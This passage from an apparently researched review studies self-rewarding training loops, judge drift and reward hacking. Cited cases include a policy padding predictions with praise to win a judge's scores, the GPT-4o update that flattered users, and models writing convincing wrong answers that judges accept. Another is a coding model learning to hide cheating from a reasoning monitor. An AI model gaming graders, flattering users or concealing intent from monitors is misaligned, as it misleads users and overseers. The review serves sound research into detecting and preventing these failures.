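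Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the models that wrote the training pairs. In half the data, a large Qwen3 model wrote every preferred answer and a very small one, which was 22.5 times less sycophantic, wrote every rejected answer. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and reversing the labels cut it to 0.6%. Yet the texts looked harmless, and only 4% of the full dataset consisted of conversations with more than one turn. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also searched this data with a model judge and probes of the model's internal activity, and found hardly any sign of sycophancy.

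Looking for compliments in the preference pairs is therefore a poor way to tell whether training on them will make a model flatter users. But a standard self-rewarding loop lacks the cause that Blank and colleagues identified, because the same model writes both answers in a pair. The judge's choices could still train the model to flatter, perhaps even if the pairs contain no visible flattery.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

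The best-known case of flattery growing in a released product involved approval from users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

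The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations praising hunger when someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for them.

The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

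This update shows how a check can share the bias of the reward, because users' approval helped to train the model and then to decide whether it was ready. Using a model judge to decide when to stop a self-rewarding loop can carry the same risk. But this was a single update and the new reward came from people, so it is not an example of a model becoming more flattering by grading its own answers.

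### Praise aimed at the judge

A policy can also flatter its judge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes models that learn to predict what a computer environment will return, such as the output of a terminal command. During reinforcement learning, a language model judge scored each prediction on five criteria. The policy learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both habits raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate.

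The developers used three safeguards:

- For some of the data, a program checks whether the prediction is correct. The judge's scores and these checks contribute to the reward in a ratio of nine to one.
- The judge's instructions identify content that has only one correct form and require an exact match there, so praise in those places earns nothing.
- Software extracts the prediction before grading, which keeps any praise in the model's private reasoning away from the judge.

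The program check may be too weak to work alone. If the judge and the check are weighted nine to one for a single prediction, the check can add or remove at most 2.5 points out of 25. Praise that gained one extra point on each of the judge's five criteria would add 4.5. The report gives no figures for how common self-praise was or how much each safeguard reduced it.

These predictions could be checked against a real output, so empty praise is easier to catch in them than in an essay or a piece of advice. For essays and advice, Kimi K2 has rules against both kinds of flattery, compliments and self-praise.

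### Evidence from repeated self-judging

No published study seems to have measured ordinary sycophancy after each round of a self-rewarding loop, although such measurements exist for answer length in several loops. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) includes sycophancy in its experiments on repeated training, but the researchers made the model sycophantic first.

The usual benchmarks would probably miss an increase in flattery. School maths problems contain no opinion for the model to agree with, and a win rate judged by GPT-4 could even go up if GPT-4 rates agreeable answers more highly.

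The closest measurements come from Sharma and colleagues, who tracked sycophancy while Claude 2 was trained with reinforcement learning. As training went on, the model's feedback depended more on what users said they liked, and it repeated more of their mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when the same preference model picked the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated fewer of users' mistakes. The preference model stayed fixed in both experiments and had been trained partly on human preferences, so neither can show what happens when the judge changes along with the model it trains.

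## Does the judge get better or worse as the model trains?

Whether the judge improves depends on the model and the test. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, a model with 70 billion parameters became slightly better at ranking answers the way people do. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters mostly ended up judging about as well as they did at the start, or worse. When researchers trained one of these smaller models directly on its own grading, it learned to give nearly everything high marks.

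### Small gains on Llama 2 70B

Yuan and colleagues gave each round's judge the same held-out answers from Open Assistant, which people had already ranked. They compared its rankings with the human ones in five ways:

| Measure | No grading examples | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order as the human ranking | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answers with a perfect 5 that people ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
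| Prompts with exactly the human ranking | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |

Both correlations are 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

Most of the improvement came before any self-grading. Training on the human-ranked grading examples raised agreement on pairs by 13.6 points, and the two self-graded rounds added 3.0. The test set was also small, with 541 examples and an average of 2.85 answers per prompt, which suggests about 190 prompts and a little over 500 pairs. The last round's gain of 1.3 points would then come from about seven pairs.

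The second measure is the closest to how the loop uses the judge, because the highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one in training. It fell slightly in the last round. With an average of 2.85 answers per prompt, a judge that gave scores of five at random would choose the answer people ranked highest about 35% of the time, so 43.2% is only modestly better than chance.

The judge's improvement is surprising because the self-graded rounds contained no examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became better at following instructions in general, including instructions to grade.

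### Training the model to judge its own judgments

The researchers behind *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* doubted that this side effect would be enough. If the judge doesn't keep improving, they argued, the policy will soon stop improving too, or start exploiting the judge's errors. They therefore gave the model a third role, the *meta-judge*, which grades the model's own grading. They started from Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on Yuan and colleagues' grading examples, and each round worked as follows:

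1. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and grades every answer 11 times.
2. For each prompt, the program selects the answer whose grades vary most, because the judge is least sure about it.
3. As meta-judge, the model compares the written judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and picks the one that applies the scoring criteria more accurately.
4. The program turns these wins into a rating for each judgment, like the Elo ratings of chess players. The judgments with the highest and lowest ratings form a preference pair.
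5. DPO trains the model on these pairs along with the usual pairs of answers.

The model tends to choose whichever judgment comes first, so a win by the first judgment counts for less than a win by the second. If the first judgment wins 68% of the time, its wins get a weight of 0.32 and wins by the second get a weight of 0.68.

The model trained on its own judgments for two rounds, then on answers alone for two more. The researchers also ran a plain self-rewarding loop for comparison. In one test, each judge picked the best and worst of seven answers by the original Llama 3, and the researchers checked whether the picks matched GPT-4's judgment. The other test used human-ranked answers from Open Assistant.

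| Round | Plain loop: GPT-4 | Plain loop: humans | Meta-Rewarding: GPT-4 | Meta-Rewarding: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 61.7% | 63.2% | 61.7% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 55.2% | 63.0% | 60.1% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 54.9% | 64.1% | 61.6% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 61.1% | 60.2% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 64.4% | 61.5% | 64.5% | 63.0% |

Meta-Rewarding's agreement with GPT-4 rose 2.8 points from the start of the first round, and the plain loop gained just as much without any judge training. Meta-Rewarding's gain came entirely in rounds three and four, after judge training had stopped. The total improvement is almost nine points when measured from the original Llama 3, which agreed with GPT-4 on 55.8% of its pairs, but much of that came from the grading examples, before the first round.

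Another set had 170 pairs on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. The judges in both loops agreed with GPT-4 on 51% to 59% of these pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

The judge's agreement with people peaked in round two and then fell back to its starting level. The researchers attribute the fall to a growing difference between the model's answers and the human-written ones in the test. If so, the judge was becoming more specialised, which may not matter in a loop where it only grades its own answers.

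Judge training still seems to have helped the policy. The final length-controlled win rate was 39.44%, compared with 35.49% for the plain loop. One possible reason is that the judges differed most after rounds one and two, and those judges labelled the pairs for the next rounds. At that stage, Meta-Rewarding's judge agreed with GPT-4 about five to seven points more often than the plain loop's judge did. But GPT-4 also decided the win rates, so a judge with preferences similar to GPT-4's has an advantage on both measures.

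### A meta-judge that prefers high scores

The meta-judge itself changed a great deal between the first round and the second:

| The meta-judge chose | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The judgment with the higher score | 63.0% | 97.7% |
| The first judgment, all comparisons | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| The first judgment, when the scores were equal | 47.8% | 87.8% |
| The first judgment, when the scores differed | 41.1% | 56.2% |

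By the second round, you can predict most of the model's choices between judgments without reading the answer being judged. The model usually picks the judgment with the higher score, and if the scores are equal, it usually picks whichever comes first.

This is unusually direct evidence of a bias growing because a model trained on its own verdicts. A moderate preference for high scores filled the training pairs with generous judgments marked as better, and the next version of the model almost always preferred high scores. But this increase was observed only once, in one model. Each round also produces new judgments to compare, so some of the change may come from differences in those judgments. Correcting for position could not prevent the increase, because swapping the order of two judgments doesn't change which one has the higher score.

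The judge became more generous as well. On answers by the original Llama 3, its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds of judge training. The policy's progress can't explain the rise, because the policy didn't write these answers. The judge also began giving scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the instructions allow only whole points. The researchers point out that these fractional scores preserve some distinctions near the top of the scale.

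### Why a generous judge teaches less

Generosity becomes a problem at the top of the scale, where good and excellent answers get the same grade.

Averaging many grades only partly helps. Suppose a judge gives each answer 11 grades, all fours or fives. At first, the better of two answers gets a five 62% of the time and the worse 38%. The judge then becomes more generous, and its odds of giving a five rise 19-fold for both answers, so they get fives 97% and 92% of the time.

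| | Average score | Better answer ranked first | Tie | Worse answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 4.50 | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Generous judge | 4.95 | 48% | 38% | 13% |

The generous judge is just as sensitive to quality in terms of odds, but it produces far more ties, which yield no preference pair. The remaining pairs are also less reliable, as the share with the wrong label rises from about 9% to 22%. If the judge eventually gave only fives, there would be no pairs.

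*Meta-Rewarding* reports the same sequence. Ties were common from the start, and more and more scores approached the maximum. The judge's tendency to score generously sped up this rise and made the judge worse at telling answers apart. The meta-judge's preference for one position also held back improvement in round three. The researchers suggest a more detailed scoring system or direct comparisons between answers.

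### Successive judges that disagree

Implicit rewards have no maximum, so they can't saturate in this way, but judges that use them can still be unreliable. When Wang and colleagues used such rewards in their loops, Llama 2's average accuracy fell from 49.4% to 48.0% after one self-graded round and to 40.1% after a second, while Llama 3's rose slightly and then slipped.

To find out what was happening to the judge, they had successive versions of the model rank the same five answers to each prompt, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

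$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Five answers make ten pairs, so if two judges order eight pairs the same way and two the opposite way, τ is 0.6. In the plain Llama 3 loop, τ averaged −0.22 for the first two judges compared and −0.08 for the next two. The judges' rankings were almost unrelated and, if anything, slightly reversed.

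The loop trains only on the best and worst answers, and the judges agreed just as poorly on those. They picked both the same best answer and the same worst answer for 3% of prompts in the first comparison and 12% in the second. Two random rankings would match on both 5% of the time. So in each round, the model trained mostly on pairs that the previous judge would not have picked.

The judge's accuracy barely changed for Llama 3 and fell sharply for Llama 2. If the new judge disagreed with the old one because it had improved, we would expect its accuracy to have risen.

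### Weighting the labels by agreement

Wang and colleagues' remedy, called CREAM, makes the model learn less from its rankings when successive judges disagree. It first converts τ to an agreement rate between 0 and 1 and averages it over all prompts:

$$C = \text{average of } \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

It then trains on every preference pair in both directions, with weight *C* on the current judge's order and weight 1 − *C* on the reverse:

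$$\mathcal{L} = -\,C\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-C)\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \Delta = h(y_w) - h(y_l)$$

As before, *h* is the implicit reward. When *C* is 1, this is ordinary DPO, whose loss keeps falling as the gap Δ widens. For any lower value of *C*, the loss is smallest at Δ = log(*C*/(1 − *C*)). That gap is about 2.4 when *C* is 0.92 and zero when *C* is 0.5. So if the judges agree no more than chance, the model learns to treat the two answers alike.

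In an appendix, Wang and colleagues continue the Llama 3 loop up to the model they call M6, which is five self-graded rounds after the starting point:

| Self-graded round | Plain loop, accuracy | CREAM, accuracy | CREAM's agreement rate *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.24% | 80.24% | |
| 1 | 80.99% | 81.72% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 80.71% | 83.37% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 79.32% | 83.65% | 0.87 |
| 4 | 75.55% | 83.08% | 0.89 |
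| 5 | 68.59% | 82.73% | 0.81 |

CREAM's accuracy peaks in round three and then falls by less than a point, while the plain loop loses more than ten points over the same two rounds. Weaker models improve less with CREAM, and the main benefit for them is avoiding the decline. After two rounds, Llama 2 7B was at 50.5%, about a point above where it started. The 13-billion-parameter version rose from 55.4% to 57.5% with CREAM and fell to 49.3% without it.

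Accuracy rose in the first round even though *C* was 0.39, which means the loss was lowest when the model slightly preferred the answer that its own judge ranked last. That round has no earlier implicit reward to compare with, so CREAM uses a ranking by the original model's plain likelihood instead. That is a different kind of score, which may explain the low agreement. In any case, the gain in that round can't have come from learning more from labels on which the judges agreed.

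CREAM also uses a single weight for the whole round, so it doesn't single out the doubtful pairs. When Wang and colleagues gave each prompt its own weight, accuracy after two rounds was 82.24%, against 83.37% with the single weight. A constant weight chosen by search reached 81.29%. Much of the benefit may come from adjusting how cautiously each round's pairs are treated as a whole, and less from identifying particular mistakes.

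### Judges can agree and both be wrong

Successive judges can agree and both be wrong. If both prefer long answers, they will rank answers consistently, and CREAM will treat the labels as reliable.

Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that shared errors are common. In CREAM's second round, successive judges put 92% of pairs in the same order, but the paper reports that the judges' overall ranking accuracy was no more than 70%. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on different data. If both figures applied to the same pairs, both judges would be wrong on at least 22% of them.

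An independent judge should catch more of these errors. In one test, Wang and colleagues measured agreement with an outside reward model instead of with the previous version of the policy. This raised Llama 2's average accuracy from 48.8% to 50.2% but made almost no difference to Llama 3 (81.6% against 81.7%). An earlier copy of a model can apparently check it about as well as an outside model if the model is strong, but not if it is weak. The test covered only one round, though, before errors had much time to build up.

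### Two verdicts from one model

In a loop with a grading prompt, the model's written grades label the pairs, and training on those labels changes its implicit reward. The grades and the implicit reward presumably agree most of the time.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tested this on Mistral 7B and found that they disagreed on about half of all pairs:

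| Round | Pairs from the previous round | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 48.3% | 52.5% |

Two unrelated judges would also disagree half the time. The disagreement in the first column is more surprising because the model had already trained on those pairs. Zhou and colleagues reason that the implicit reward stays close to the labels it learned from, so this disagreement mainly means that the new written grades contradict those of the previous judge.

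The most likely explanation is that the written grades were poor. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, grades from this version of Mistral were right only about 50% of the time, excluding ties, compared with about 60% for Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. Grades that are no better than chance will disagree with any other set of grades about half the time. Wang and colleagues had similar trouble with Llama 3 8B. With written grades, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 77.6% in the first round, whereas with implicit rewards it rose slightly.

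When the two verdicts agreed, they were right more often than either was alone. But in the plain loop with the instruction-tuned Mistral, even the verdicts that agreed became less accurate from round to round. This is fairly direct evidence that the judge got worse, although it comes from a single small model.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy adds a loss term that pushes the two verdicts to agree whenever at least one is sufficiently confident, and uses only the pairs on which they agree for DPO. The model recomputes both verdicts at every training step, so the judge changes within a round as well as between rounds. Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, while the plain loop with written grades ended where it had started, at 10.7%. With the instruction-tuned Mistral, the joint verdicts also became more accurate over the rounds.

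This method can't detect errors that the two verdicts share, either. Both tended to favour longer answers, so Zhou and colleagues had to add a separate length penalty.

### Does an outside judge do better?

Some of these experiments also tried a separate reward model as the judge:

| Starting model and measure | Model's own judge | Own judge with an agreement check | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|
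| Llama 2 7B, accuracy after two rounds | 40.1% | 50.5% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, accuracy after two rounds | 80.7% | 83.4% | 82.1% |
| Mistral 7B, length-controlled win rate after three rounds | 10.7% | 24.9% | 15.9% |

The outside judge beat the unaided model every time, but by very different amounts. It greatly helped Llama 2, the weakest model on those questions, while Llama 3 and Mistral did better with their own judge and an agreement check than with the outside judge. Llama 3's result is more impressive because the outside judge for the two Llama models also had the known answers.

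In *Meta-Rewarding*, an outside judge did worse than the model's own judge, even though the latter had no such check. After one round of training with Starling-RM-34B, a reward model about four times the size of the policy, the length-controlled win rate fell from 25.5% to 24.6%. With the model's own judge, it rose to 27.9%. The researchers suspect that Starling's preference for long answers caused the drop. Zhou and colleagues suggest that outside judges may also do poorly because they learned from other models' answers and may misjudge those of a policy that keeps changing.

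These results don't show whether a loop can work without outside preference data. All the loops began with outside examples, and in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, such examples improved the judge far more than the self-graded rounds did.

### Changing the evaluator on purpose

A judge that never changes can also become less useful, because the policy's answers change. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *EvoRS* that as training went on, a fixed scorer gave the policy's answers increasingly similar scores, so it could no longer separate good ones from bad ones. They therefore had an AI agent revise the scoring system every five training steps. The agent could change the criteria, how each criterion produces a score, and how the scores combine.

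Before adopting a revision, the method applies the old system and several proposed new ones to the same recent answers. It switches only if a new system corrects the problem the agent identified and still separates good answers from bad ones elsewhere.

They trained a small Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on writing and role-play, using a separate Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters to do the grading. Three other models scored the final answers on two benchmarks:

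| Scoring system during training | Writing (WritingBench) | Role-play (CoSER) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed general criteria | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Only the criteria change | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| EvoRS's final system, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |

In the fourth row, the researchers used EvoRS's final scoring system from the start of training, and it helped little. The best way to score answers therefore apparently depends on how far the policy has trained. The effect is large for role-play but less than a point for writing.

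EvoRS uses a separate model as the grader and changes only its instructions and the scoring rules, so it is not a self-rewarding loop. In a self-rewarding loop, training the policy also changes the judge, and the new judge usually isn't tested before it labels the next set of pairs. EvoRS tests a revised grader before using it and can reject the revision. Without the option to reject, its role-play score fell from 65.7 to 63.9.

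Updating the evaluator can also fail. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that an evaluator and a policy that keep adapting to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. It cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeatedly refreshing a reward model reduced over-optimisation, but only with certain methods of updating the model and carrying over data from earlier rounds. It also describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a coding model's reasoning for signs of cheating. When the monitor's verdicts became part of the training reward, the model could learn to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat.

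## Can the scores rise while the answers do not improve?

Yes, in several experiments on questions with known answers, training made a judge accept more and more of a model's answers while accuracy stayed flat or fell. But in one training loop, accuracy tripled before it collapsed, so a rising score can also accompany real progress for a while.

Mathematics and code are useful for studying this because a program can check the final answer without showing the judge the answer key.

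### A hidden answer key

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, the school maths problems that Yuan and colleagues also used. In each round of the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. The same model then scored each answer from 0 to 1 without a reference answer, and answers that scored at least 0.5 counted as accepted. Zhou then used DPO to train the model on pairs of answers to the same question, one accepted and one rejected. Separately, a program checked the model's answers to 1,319 test questions against the answer key, which was not used in training.

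Zhou also turned off the model's usual reasoning and made it reply in a fixed format with a short solution, to keep accuracy low and give the judge many wrong answers to catch.

Training raised the judge's pass rate from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In longer runs of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy barely changed.

### The judge-truth gap and its ceiling

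The judge-truth gap is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Let *a* be the accuracy, *f* the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts) and *m* the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts some correct answers and some wrong ones:

$$\text{pass rate} = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - a\,m$$

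Here is the calculation for 1,000 questions, using the judge's error rates from one of the three runs and the average accuracy:

| Per 1,000 questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 209 | 202 |
| Correct answers accepted | 201 | 195 |
| Wrong answers | 791 | 798 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 515 | 723 |
| All answers accepted | 716 | 918 |
| Gap | 507 (0.51) | 716 (0.72) |

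The judge accepted nearly all correct answers throughout, so the change comes from the share of wrong answers it accepted (the false-positive rate), which rose from 65.1% to 90.6%. The average gap over the three runs was 0.735. About two thirds of that gap existed before training because the judge was already lenient.

A judge can accept at most all of the answers, so *f* cannot exceed 1 and the gap cannot exceed 1 − *a*. A model that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of at most 0.80, and one that is right 90% of the time can have a gap of at most 0.10. These are upper limits on how misleading the scores can be, and the actual gap may be smaller.

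Zhou compared the ceiling with the gap in four settings:

| Setting | Starting accuracy | Ceiling | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 0.791 | 0.735 | 90.6% |
| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93.0% |
| 4B model, written reasoning | 83.6% | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54.0% |
| 4B model, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

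TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The gap there is negative because the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct.

When the models reasoned in writing, they were right 76–88% of the time and the gap was only about 0.09 to 0.13. This is an important limit on the main result, because developers normally let models reason. But the gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers, and the judge in the third row still accepted more than half of them.

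Harder questions do not necessarily make the gap large again. On difficult competition problems, the 4B model was right 64% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning, and the gap before any training was again 0.086, far below the ceiling of 0.36.

### What the controls rule out

To test whether the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, Zhou repeated the training but used the answer key to choose the preferred answers. The gap changed by less than 0.01, so DPO alone does not inflate the judge's scores. But accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points, even with these perfect labels. The model could hardly improve in this restricted format, which partly explains the flat accuracy in the main experiment.

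The later wrong answers were more convincing than the earlier ones. When the original model judged them, it accepted 89%, compared with 65% before. The rise in the pass rate therefore cannot be due only to the judge becoming more generous, as the judge in *Meta-Rewarding* did. Length bias does not explain the original model's higher acceptance rate either, because the wrong answers it accepted were shorter than before.

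Nor is this only a matter of a model favouring its own answers, because other models accepted the same errors:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65.1% → 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% → 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% → 91.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% → 76.6% |
| Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 43.8% → 55.2% |

Even the panel of three passed 55% of the wrong answers in this run, and 65% on average over three runs. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would still have passed about 47% in this run. Most of the panel's mistakes therefore come from how lenient each judge is, and the errors the judges share add about eight percentage points.

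Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

The outcome also depends on chance and on the starting judge. When Zhou ran the loop with Gemma 3 12B, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. The effect was weaker with Llama 3.1 8B, probably because that model initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers.

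All these models are small. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a stronger model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, to solve hard maths problems against a weaker, frozen judge, and they also saw the reward rise while accuracy fell.

### When accuracy rises first and then collapses

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained the base model Qwen3-4B-Base on the same school maths problems and let it write out its solutions. After each solution, they asked the current version of the model "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. The judge therefore changed with every training update.

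Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when the reward came from the answer key. At the start, this model had nearly as much room for a large judge-truth gap as the one in Zhou's main experiment, but its rising accuracy removed most of that room. The results probably differ because of what each model could learn. A base model that can write out its reasoning has unused ability, and some of the early gain may come from learning to put the final answer in the required format.

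Rentschler and Roberts then continued training long after accuracy had levelled off, and accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Averaging the rewards from four different models made the curve smoother but did not prevent the collapse. In a shorter comparison, a frozen copy of the starting model worked about as well as the changing judge, so the changes to the judge may matter little here.

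Stopping early avoids the collapse, but knowing when to stop requires measuring accuracy. Rentschler and Roberts prevented most of the damage by showing the judge the true answers to a small fraction of the training questions before asking whether the model's answers were correct. Accuracy stayed stable with true answers on 10% of the questions and declined only slightly with 1%.

They suggest that these examples keep the judge's standard of correctness from shifting. The logarithm in the reward may also help, because it heavily penalizes a mistake that the judge recognizes. Suppose a convincing wrong solution gets a 0.99 probability of "Yes" and a plain correct one gets 0.90. On an ordinary question, the wrong solution scores log(0.99/0.90), or about 0.1, higher than the correct one. If the judge has seen the true answer, it might give the wrong solution 0.001 and the correct one 0.99, so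 the wrong solution scores 6.9 lower. Over 100 questions, writing convincing wrong solutions instead of correct ones gains 9.5 points if the judge has seen none of the true answers and 2.5 points if it has seen one, but loses about 60 points if it has seen ten.

These probabilities are invented, and the experiment covers one model and one set of problems. But the experiment does suggest that developers need far fewer true answers to keep a loop's scores accurate than to train a model on true answers alone.

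### Confident mistakes

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured three properties of the rewards in loops based on majority agreement:

- **Noise** is the average distance between the reward and the correct reward of 0 or 1.
- **Coupling** is how closely the reward follows what the policy would have given itself.
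- **Skew** shows whether the errors lean towards rewarding wrong answers or towards withholding reward from right ones.

Suppose a model solves a problem 16 times, and ten attempts give 42, four give the correct answer 41, and two give 40. Majority voting rewards 42 and not 41, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong, and the noise (the average error in the reward) is 0.88. If each attempt's reward is instead the share of attempts that gave the same answer, 42 earns 0.63 and 41 earns 0.25, and the noise falls to 0.59. But if 42 had been correct, majority voting would have made no errors, while the softer reward would have had a noise of 0.31.

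The softer reward is therefore safer when the model is wrong but less accurate when it is right. The loop cannot distinguish these cases because its only signal is the model's confidence.

Tan and colleagues tested which errors do the most harm by training a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic with majority-vote rewards. They used the true answers to correct some of the rewards:

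| Rewards corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of false positives | 66.6% |
| 30% of false positives | 75.4% |
| 50% of false positives | 83.1% |
| All false positives | 96.0% |
| All false negatives | 74.8% |

Correcting 30% of the false positives (wrong answers that were rewarded) helped about as much as correcting every false negative (right answers that were not). The comparison is not quite even, since the two kinds of error may not have been equally common. But in another experiment, with artificial errors of the same total size, rewarding wrong answers again did more harm than withholding reward from right ones.

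The proposed remedy, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), trains two copies of the model on different questions and pools their attempts. Suppose the correct answer is 41. The first copy answers 42 in six of its eight attempts and 41 in the other two, while the second copy answers 41 in seven attempts and 42 in one. On its own, the first copy would reward 42, but in the pool 41 leads by nine attempts to seven.

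RLER then blends the majority-vote reward with the softer one and relies more on the majority when confidence is high. In this example, 41 earns about 0.81 and 42 earns 0.19, if we leave out an adjustment for the probability of individual words. The method also limits how many attempts it trains on for each answer, so a doubtful majority has less influence. Finally, it merges the copies into one model.

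The main test used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and six sets of competition-style problems:

| Training | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model judges its own answers | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority voting | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Best earlier method without true answers | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

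RLER performed almost as well as training with true answers. But it slightly reduced the share of problems that the model could solve at least once in eight attempts, so it seems to have made good answers more frequent without helping the model solve new problems.

Self-judging roughly halved accuracy in this test, but it raised the small Qwen model's accuracy on arithmetic from 41.5% to 48.3%. RLER works because the two copies make different mistakes, so it will reward a wrong answer that both copies favour.

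### How fast and how far a judge can be fooled

A judge may resist hacking for longer if it is much more capable than the policy, or its own skill may matter more than the gap between them. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared these explanations using 12 pairings of a policy and a frozen judge on school maths. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion. Each judge answered "Yes" or "No" without writing out any reasoning.

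No pairing gained more than 4 percentage points in average accuracy on new questions at any point in training. Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it. These are some of the results for the smaller policy:

| Judge | Judge's skill (AUC) | Wrong answers accepted, start → late in training | Accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 43% → 99% | 33% → 2% |
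| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |

AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

With the OLMo 2 1B judge, the final gap was about 0.98, because the judge accepted almost every answer and only 2% were correct. This gap exceeded the ceiling of 0.67 based on the starting accuracy, so that ceiling is a reliable forecast only if accuracy does not fall.

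More skilled judges were generally fooled less deeply. Wang measured depth as the rise in the false-positive rate divided by the largest rise possible. For the Qwen2.5 7B judge, the rate rose from 16% to 47%, about 0.37 of the possible 84 points. Across the 12 pairings, the correlation between the judge's skill and this depth was −0.69. Model family also mattered, since the two 7B judges and the 8B judge in the table had very different results despite their similar size.

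The results on speed count against the idea that the difference in ability between judge and policy sets the pace. The 3B judge was further ahead of the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge was of the 1.5B policy, based on both the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy. Yet the 3B judge lost half of its remaining room in about 26 training steps, while the 7B judge took about 90. A second comparison planned in advance pointed the same way, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

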